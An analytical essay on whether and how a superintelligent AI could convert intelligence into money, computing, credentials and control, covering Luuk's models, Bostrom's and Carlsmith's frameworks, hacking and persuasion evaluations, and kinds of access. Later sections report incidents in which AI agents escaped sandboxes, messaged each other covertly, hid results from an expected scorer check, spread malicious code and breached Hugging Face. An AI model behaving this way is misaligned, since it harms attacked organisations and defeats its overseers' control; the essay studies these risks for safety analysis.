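Readers objected that a player needs control, and this limits only prediction. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had already explained that they catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, avoiding the chaotic part of the board. A commenter adds that fast reactions can make up for poor prediction. For example, the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but simple high-speed controllers correct it before small errors can grow. Someone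 who only cared about the score could also pay a professional to play, move the ball with a magnet, or open the back of the machine.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument would apply equally to people, who plan successfully in a world full of chaotic systems. Chaos would protect humanity from a superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and there is no good reason to believe they have.

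These objections refute the claim that chaos sets a general limit on skill. But the methods of control they describe all depend on physical devices, such as a flipper, a magnet or a reactor's controllers, and somebody has to be able to operate them. A system that can only exchange text with a few people gets feedback when they reply, and can correct its course only through what they agree to do. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a long plan that has to run without correction, but a minor one for a system that already has sensors and machines in the right places.

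People are partly chaotic too, with both chaotic and non-chaotic processes at every scale from molecules to societies, according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023). The paper rejects the claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general, since some of it is predictable long in advance. Even where behaviour is unpredictable, someone trying to persuade a guard does not need to foresee the whole conversation, because they can listen to each answer before choosing what to say next.

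### Steps that take a fixed time

Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Many experiments also cannot start until earlier ones have produced results. Because of these delays, Amodei thinks a large project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence could reduce.

He nevertheless guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He argues that most progress comes from a small number of discoveries, about one a year, and that the same researchers often make several of them. This suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so scientists could pursue them at the same time.

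Amodei is even open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one, though both are at least a hundredfold speed-up. He can hold both views because laboratories working in parallel can make many independent discoveries in the time it takes to make one, but when each experiment depends on the one before, the work takes at least as long as all the steps combined.

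Amodei expects AI to gradually get around many of these delays by developing new methods, such as tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* goes further, doubting that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or circumvent most of the bottlenecks. They disagree mostly about how soon this could happen. A system trying to gain means in secret would have to get through the slow period first, but the delay would help people only if they noticed and used the time to respond.

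### People who have to agree

Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks that about two months would have been justified. If he is right, most of the delay came from institutions rather than biology. He also says that nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears.

However, he is writing about AI that shares human aims, and he assumes it would not want to break laws or hurt people to get its way. A system willing to lie, forge documents or pay bribes might get around a refusal, so consent is a less dependable limit than the other three.

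Luuk replies that deceiving one person is not enough if that person can't grant the access alone. An organisation can require two people to approve a transfer separately and to confirm it through a channel the requester doesn't control. How much protection consent provides depends on how well organisations design these steps and whether staff follow them.

### Luuk's ordering of access, knowledge and intelligence

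Luuk combines several of these limits in a model. He defines intelligence narrowly. Of two systems with the same knowledge and the same computing budget, the more intelligent one more often proposes hypotheses that pass an experimental test. Knowledge covers what a system can read with the permissions it starts with. What he calls "control", the set of actions the system can actually carry out, is access in the vocabulary used here. Each of the three gets a score between 0 and 1, and a system's impact on the world is

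I·K·C + K·C + C

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is access. The first term represents new discoveries. The second represents following known procedures, which requires little intelligence. The last represents the effects of access alone, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with it.

If intelligence, knowledge and access each score 1, the total is 3. Reducing only intelligence to 0 lowers the total to 2, reducing only knowledge lowers it to 1, and reducing only access lowers it to 0. Luuk concludes that access matters most, then knowledge, then intelligence, and that AI governance should concentrate on restricting access and knowledge.

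The formula states this ordering but is not evidence for it. Luuk chose the terms so that nothing happens without access, and he calls the result an accounting device rather than a calibrated law. The formula also treats the three scores as separate, although the main dispute is over whether a sufficiently intelligent system could raise its own access. He addresses that possibility elsewhere, in a chain of conditions for a rapid catastrophe: a superintelligence has the necessary knowledge or acquires it quickly, quickly turns it into decisive access, and then misuses that access. He argues that well-designed institutions can slow the step from knowledge to access.

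### How much faster a better guesser succeeds

The more informative part of Luuk's paper is a model of research as a search through hypotheses. Suppose a share r of the available hypotheses are productive. With probability b, an agent identifies the best one and tests it. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

b + (1 − b)r

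Here b stands for intelligence. It affects which hypothesis the agent tests, but not how long the test takes.

If 5% of the hypotheses in a field are productive, a strong agent with b = 0.9 succeeds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 of its tests, and a weaker one with b = 0.1 succeeds in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The strong agent is therefore about 6.2 times as fast.

Now suppose a project needs 20 successes, one after another, and each test takes 30 days. The strong agent needs about 22 tests, or 660 days. The weaker one needs about 138 tests, or 4,140 days, which is more than eleven years. Even a perfect guesser would need 600 days. If each test takes a minute, the strong agent finishes in about 22 minutes and the weaker one in 138. The strong agent's relative advantage is the same in both cases, but people have nearly two years to notice what is happening when each test takes 30 days, and less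 than half an hour when each takes a minute.

The same formula shows that resources can replace intelligence. If 20 teams, each with b = 0.1, independently choose and test a hypothesis at every stage, the chance that at least one succeeds at a given stage is 1 − 0.855²⁰, or about 96%. They would finish in roughly 630 days, slightly ahead of the strong agent with its single laboratory. Luuk makes the related point that testing on a large scale takes permissions and resources, so a system without access can't run thousands of experiments at once.

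### What the simulations found

Luuk also ran simulations in which agents searched an artificial set of 100 yes-or-no hypotheses. The value of each hypothesis depended on the state of some others, and agents could test some only after confirming earlier ones. In most scenarios he added worthless hypotheses as distractions. He compared five levels of intelligence in six scenarios and ran each combination 100 times. The table shows the average time agents with b = 0.1 and b = 0.9 took to achieve every available gain. A quick test takes one unit of time, and a physical experiment takes 100.

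| Scenario | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no worthless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge already available, 75% worthless | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, little knowledge at the start | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approval steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, little knowledge at the start | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
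| Physical, with approval steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the first two scenarios, adding worthless hypotheses raises the strong agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, almost entirely by slowing the weaker agent. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden catastrophe, because superintelligence hardly speeds up an easy task, and a task hard enough for intelligence to matter probably also involves slow experiments. The point about easy tasks is not very reassuring, because either agent would finish an easy and dangerous task quickly.

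The approval steps slow the testing of ten hypotheses, chosen from those that the most others depend on. In the digital scenario, each of the ten takes 20 times as long as usual to test, and the strong agent goes from being 8.6 times as fast as the weaker one to 2.8 times as fast. Luuk concludes that approval steps slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. That is correct as a ratio, since the strong agent takes 4.9 times as long as before and the weaker one only 1.6 times. But the steps add more time for the weaker agent, 56 units against 41, and the strong agent with approval steps still finishes well before the weaker agent without them.

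The simulated approvals are also easier to get than real ones, because they always come through after a wait, whereas a real official can refuse. But they are harder to bypass, because no agent can forge an approval, steal a key or find a way round the check. The simulation therefore measures how much a delay hinders an agent that cannot avoid it, and provides no evidence about whether a superintelligence could avoid it.

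### Whether the advantage has a ceiling

Luuk claims that a more intelligent agent's advantage has a ceiling, however hard the problem is. As productive hypotheses become rarer, r approaches zero and the advantage approaches the ratio of the two agents' b values. If those values are 0.9 and 0.1, the more intelligent agent can be at most nine times as fast.

This result depends on the odd assumption that a weaker agent with b = 0.1 picks out the best hypothesis one time in ten, whether there are twenty candidates or twenty billion. People succeed less often as problems get harder. A good student who can solve one in ten difficult exercises will not solve one in ten of the great unsolved problems in mathematics.

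If the weaker agent lacks this ability and only guesses, its b is zero and its chance of success is r. In the example with r = 0.05, the advantage is then 0.905/0.05, or about 18 times instead of 6.2. It rises to about 90 times if 1% of hypotheses are productive, and to about 900 times if 0.1% are. The advantage grows without limit as the problem gets harder.

Luuk tested an almost random agent, with b = 0.0009, and found that the strong agent was up to 82 times as fast. But the formula still gives the almost random agent a small fixed success rate, so the ratio of their speeds is capped at 1,000 instead of 9. The strong agent's 0.9 is just as arbitrary, since a superintelligence might also do worse on harder problems. The real ratio could be larger or smaller than nine, and the model can't determine which.

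He also finds that a perfect guesser is only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as the agent with b = 0.9, and infers that further intelligence would add little. This result too comes mostly from how he set up the model, because an agent that already succeeds in 90% of its tests has little room to improve. A more intelligent researcher might instead design an experiment that settles many questions at once, or find a route that needs fewer steps. Luuk replies that new methods need testing too, but acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

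The minimum time is better supported than the ceiling. If a goal requires 20 successive experiments of 30 days each, it will take at least 600 days, whatever the values of b and r. Anyone who expects a faster result has to explain how the system would skip or shorten some of the experiments.

Luuk's paper is a single-author preprint, and its simulations use invented hypotheses instead of data from real research or AI systems. He says the simulations illustrate the consequences of his assumptions and do not model deployed systems. The simulations leave out competition between developers and knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

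### Fast digital routes

Luuk concedes that purely digital routes can be fast. A program searching for a software flaw can often check a guess within seconds, and can test many guesses in parallel. He says that money transfers at machine speed, and changes to cloud computers by someone with the right credentials, may be over before anyone can respond. He also describes cases where a dangerous machine already exists and only a narrow authorisation check protects it, so a system that got past the check would not need to invent anything.

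Luuk therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or several people's approval before an important digital action. He expects commercial pressure to work against this, because companies want their AI systems to act widely and quickly. Some people who hold the opposite view argue that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to its most important permissions, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this were true, restricting access would ultimately be futile and only alignment would be left. But he argues that the AI would still have to find the flaw, have enough access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. In his view, whether it could do so depends on how people built the system it was attacking.

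This concession covers much of what a superintelligence would need first. Slow experiments are a serious obstacle to inventing a new weapon or a new kind of factory, but money, computing time and passwords already exist, and people routinely transfer them electronically. A system that took them could then pay for the laboratories and staff its slower plans required.

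## Which abilities turn thinking into means

A system would need different abilities to steal a password, rent a computer or earn a wage. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", and *Superintelligence 8* gives the uses he saw for each.

| Superpower | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Become better at thinking, and so at the other five |
| Strategy | Reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
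| Social manipulation | Escape human control, win support and steer what people do |
| Hacking | Steal hardware, money and infrastructure, or escape human control |
| Technology research | Create military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Earning money | Pay for the rest of the plan |

He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could outdo any hacker would not have a hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own AI systems, could together match it.

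In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses a lower standard with three conditions. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model fairly accurately represents what would follow from gaining or keeping power. A system with strategic awareness could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power, and would use the answer in its plans.

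A system can meet one condition without the others. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request but doesn't use it to pursue anything isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense. But a system that only answers questions can meet all three conditions, and so can a group of smaller systems working together.

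Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. A system that beats the best human hackers meets his first condition and could probably obtain some money or computers. It would need abilities closer to Bostrom's standard to keep them while governments tried to take them back.

### How one ability can buy another

A system would not need all six abilities at the start. Bostrom suggested that an AI with strong research skills could build its own social skills. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* added that a very persuasive system could get human AI researchers to help it, that a system with a lot of money could hire them, and that it could get the money by hacking or through ordinary business.

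A system whose one great strength is programming could earn $10,000 from freelance work, rent computers with the money, and use them for research that makes it a better programmer, so that it earns more the next time. That much money already buys a lot of AI work. In a 2026 security test, an AI model typically needed $168 worth of computing to break into a well-defended simulated network, so $10,000 would have paid for about 59 such runs.

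The chain grows only if the system gets back more than it spends. If each dollar it spends returns g dollars by the end of a round, after n rounds it has gⁿ times what it started with. With one round a month for a year, g = 1.2 multiplies the money almost ninefold, while g = 0.9 leaves 28% of it.

Each exchange also involves somebody else, such as a customer, a bank or a cloud company, who might notice something odd. As an invented example, suppose each round takes three exchanges and each exchange has a 5% chance of exposing the system. Its chance of getting through the year's 36 exchanges unnoticed is then 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. A secret plan could therefore fail even if every step made a profit, though a system that earned its money openly would have less to hide.

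### Hacking

Hacking can yield computers, money and credentials directly, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than the other abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

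AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it for the models to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

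The researchers gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier networks. This is agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, and the experiments were fast and digital, so slow laboratory work could not delay them. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

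The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network had no real users and no cloud services. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details.

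AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. That description is fair when nobody interferes with the models, but they might do worse against a real company, where someone could notice a 15-hour intrusion partway through. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Help Net Security quotes his view that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own.

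AI systems have been less successful in tests on real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the challenges Irregular rated easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's ratings are an imperfect guide to what AI systems find difficult.

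In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating none of its earlier models had received. The company restricts what users can do with the model's cybersecurity abilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Such refusals make the model less useful to a human attacker, but they would offer much less protection if the model were pursuing its own goal, because there would be no request to refuse.

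An intruder in a company's network can lose the means it has gained, because the company can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore its backups. Stolen money can last longer, but banks sometimes reverse transfers.

### Persuasion

A persuasive system could get people to lend it money, equipment, credentials or their labour. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

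The donations are the more relevant result because donors gave up something of value. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving to a charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the experiment doesn't refute their prediction. But the result is hard to reconcile with the broader idea that skilled humans are already close to the limit of persuasion.

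Fundraising also differs from persuading a particular administrator to hand over a password, because a fundraiser can fail with nine people in ten and still do well. A system that needs one administrator's help has to persuade that administrator, unless many other people could provide the same help. If each of 1,000 employees had a 1% chance of agreeing to an improper request, about ten would likely agree, but some of the other 990 would probably tell someone about it.

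Nobody has a clear idea of what persuasion far above the human level would look like. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined a system that could study someone's internet activity and work out what, if anything, it could say to get that person to agree to a request. Some people may refuse certain requests whatever anyone says. Another reader doubted that manipulation could become a superpower, given how little the Soviet Union had achieved with it.

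### Earning money

Money is the most flexible means, because it can buy most of the others. Readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about how much money an AI could make. One feared that an AI could trade shares so well that it gathered a significant proportion of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make people trade in person and on paper, rather than let one trader dominate them. A third pointed out that trading might bring in billions, but the system would have to buy and run companies to go much further.

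The objections apply to making an enormous fortune. A system could rent more computers with far less money, and nobody would close a stock market to stop it from making a few hundred thousand dollars.

AI systems can already do some of the office work that people get paid for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, and the test supplies the tasks. To earn a living, a system would also have to find customers, open an account and get paid.

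### AI research

In practice, an AI system would gain the first of Bostrom's superpowers, improving its own intelligence, by doing AI research. Developers' own figures suggest rapid progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate this. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

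METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed in November with a long investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the claim that matters most for predicting what comes next.

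Smaller studies have tested whether AI can do a researcher's whole job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

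The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A company can go twice as fast because AI writes its code and runs its experiments, while people still choose what is worth investigating. The evidence doesn't show whether progress would continue at that pace without people making those choices.

Unlike hacking and persuasion, AI research also requires some of the means that a system would be using it to obtain. Claude's contributions, for example, depend on Anthropic's computers, staff and budget. A system working at Anthropic may become more capable, but it gains no computers of its own. To improve itself in secret elsewhere, it would first have to find computers.

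### Long tasks

All these abilities are more useful to a system that can keep working towards a goal for a long time. The standard measure of this is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes or run all night.

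By May 2026 the test's tasks were too short for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the test in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach about ten working weeks after a year.

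A 50% success rate is low for a dangerous plan. If a plan needs five week-long tasks in a row, and the system has a 50% chance at each, it will complete all five about 3% of the time. It can do much better if it can retry the tasks it fails, as a programmer does when code doesn't run. But it may not be able to retry after some failures, such as a clumsy attempt to steal money.

Critics think people read too much into METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the original test measures software engineering, although the graph's admirers use it to predict that AI will replace office workers generally. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete successfully 80%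 of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's graph would predict.

One likely reason for the gap is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a good research direction.

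On this account, the abilities most useful for gaining means should develop unevenly. Hacking and routine paid work should improve faster than long deceptions, because a computer can quickly check whether an intruder has got into a machine or a payment has arrived, but not whether a cover story will still satisfy a suspicious accountant months later. A system could still learn something about deception from the enormous amount that people have written about it.

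### Self-replication

A system that could copy itself onto other computers could do more work at once and would be harder to switch off. In *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI tested the parts of this process separately: obtaining a copy of the model, acquiring money and computers, installing the copy, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions.

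Models did poorly at passing identity checks and at setting up copies of themselves that would keep running. Other people can block both tasks, by refusing a customer or shutting down a machine. These results are from 2025 and are probably well out of date, since newer models are much better at related tasks such as hacking.

A system's success rates on separate parts of a task can also give a misleading picture of how well it would do the whole task. A system that succeeds at each of four parts 80% of the time will complete all four in a row only 41% of the time if the failures are independent. But a skilled system might recover from a failed part by trying another way, and then the 41% figure would be too low.

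### Technology and laboratory work

By inventing new technology, a system could gain machines that nobody else has. Part of inventing is pure thinking, and AI has become much better at that. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But unlike mathematical proofs, most technologies require materials or equipment.

A system without hands would have to work through people, like the couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory in a scenario on Yudkowsky and Soares's site. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a much weaker version of this idea in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to do a series of biology tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence,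 against 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but that could also be due to chance.

The trial suggests that good written advice doesn't quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. But it tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. A system looking for help would also have good reason to hire an experienced technician, who already has the manual skills the beginners lacked.

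### How directly each ability yields means

Hacking is the most direct route, because the system can take money, computers or credentials without the owner's agreement. Persuasion is the next most direct. It requires somebody's agreement, but one person can sometimes provide money, access and physical labour together. Earning money is slower and usually requires an account in somebody's name, but it is the least likely to provoke resistance, because customers want what they are paying for.

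Self-replication ranks below these three because it needs computers, which one of them has to supply. AI research also needs computers, and it produces a more capable system that still has to turn its new abilities into means. Technology research is even slower because it needs laboratories, materials and people to work with them.

This order ranks the abilities by how directly they provide means, but an indirect ability may matter more in the end. One reader of Bostrom's book thought self-improvement was the most important superpower, because a system that had it could develop the others. That is plausible if the system's developers let it use their computers to improve AI. A system that starts with little more than a text channel would need hacking and persuasion first.

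Strategy determines whether a system can combine the other abilities and keep what it gains, though it yields no means by itself. The same reader thought that ordinary human strategy would be enough for a system with one of the other superpowers. That might be true while nobody suspects anything. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI prepares in secret, following a robust long-term plan and appearing to behave well, before it acts openly. But once people were alerted, they would learn from the system's moves and could cut off its money and computers.

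Evidence about this is very thin. Zero Energy had no defenders who responded, METR's horizons mostly concern tasks in which nobody is trying to make the model fail, and a canvasser's audience is not an opponent. AI systems do plan against opponents in games, and Carlsmith mentions AlphaStar, which carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods in the computer game StarCraft. But AlphaStar learned from a huge number of practice matches under fixed rules. A system trying to outmanoeuvre a government would have few chances to practise, and its opponents could change the rules.

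## Access that is granted and access that is taken

These abilities are useless without access, such as a network to hack or a person to persuade. Access comes in five kinds. Information is whatever the system can read, from its training text to a company's payroll. Computing is processor time and storage, which limit how long the system can work on a problem and how many copies of it can run at once. Channels to people let it ask, persuade or deceive. Networks and software tools let it act on other computers, for instance by running a program. Authority covers credentials, money and control of physical equipment, which let the system direct a bank, a server or a machine without persuading anyone.

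The boundaries are loose. A password is only information until some computer accepts it, and then it is authority.

### One model in three settings

A furniture wholesaler might use the same AI model in three settings. At first, the model only answers questions typed by one employee. Then the firm connects it to the order mailbox so it can read and send messages. Finally, the firm gives it administrator rights so it can repair faults on the company's computers overnight.

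| Access | Text answers only | Company mailbox | Administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What the employee types in | Years of correspondence | Nearly every file |
| Computing | Enough to answer | Enough to handle the mail | The company's servers |
| Channels to people | One employee | Customers, suppliers and staff | The same people, under any employee's name |
| Networks and tools | None | Sending and receiving mail | Any program it installs |
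| Authority | None | Accounts tied to the mailbox | The right to hand out permissions |

In the first setting, everything the model does passes through the employee. To divert a payment, it would have to put a false account number in an answer, and the employee would have to use the number without checking it.

If a firm gives an AI system access to a mailbox so that it can write to people, the system can also learn from old messages who approves payments, how that person writes and when they are away. It can take over accounts that the firm never meant to share, because many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link.

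An administrator can create accounts, give them permissions and often switch off the logs that record what happened. A model with administrator access could widen its own access without anyone's approval, and might be able to delete the evidence. It would still face barriers outside the company's computers, such as a bank that phones a director before releasing a large payment.

The model is equally intelligent in all three settings, which fits Luuk's view that access matters more than intelligence. But the two are hard to score separately. Given the same mailbox, a simple program would only sort the old messages, while a cleverer one could work out which accounts they unlock.

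### How one kind of access leads to another

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a 2026 security test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. The model needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It found no free phone service, and it tried several ways to get money for a paid one, all of which failed. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

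Nobody had told the model to get money or a phone number. Each was useful for the next step, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The phone check was an obstacle, but only at the providers that used it.

The package contained harmful code. Over about an hour, 15 real computer systems installed and ran it, including one at a security company. The code sent that company's credentials to the model, which used them to reach more of the company's systems. The model gained this access by starting from a free email address, and it had no information about the company when it published the package.

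A list of a system's permissions can therefore be misleading, because it may not show everything those permissions make possible. OpenAI runs some tests in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems. These sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents inside could install software from a shared store, which could fetch files from outside. The store also became a channel between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. An agent could leave a message there with only the permission it already used to install software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

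### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

News reports in 2026 described many different events as AI "escaping" or "going rogue". Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four kinds of activity that these phrases conflate. Breaking in means getting into someone else's system without authorisation. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the AI. In a full escape, an AI would keep running somewhere its developers could not shut it down. In an infiltration, it would work against an organisation from a trusted position inside it.

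Sourbut says that the first two have already happened, and that the other two remain hypothetical but may be near. He also points out that human criminals break in every day. This costs trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but he considers the damage largely manageable.

A system that already has an internet connection can break into other computers without escaping its sandbox. A successful break-in of this kind is evidence about the victim's defences, not the sandbox. Full escape and infiltration matter most to the claim about superintelligence, because they would let a system keep its means of acting after its developers had tried to take them away.

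### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, turning off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, with access to the software store but not the internet. The models involved in what followed were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

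The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the software store, and began leaving messages there. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

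By July 9 some agents had reached the public internet. The next day one of them found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, in a public dataset. On July 11 hundreds of agents dropped other projects to attack the platform, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran their own code on 41 of its dataset-processing units, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says the agents went from a single unit to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

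METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of making contact. They held back the flags because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so METR believes the calculated flags would have passed, which would mean the agents had no need to attack Hugging Face.

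Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, cut the intruders off on July 13, and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected a separate intrusion in which agents had gained administrator rights over some of OpenAI's own research computers. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

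Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they advised could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the software store, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7, and a day later agents had a new message board running.

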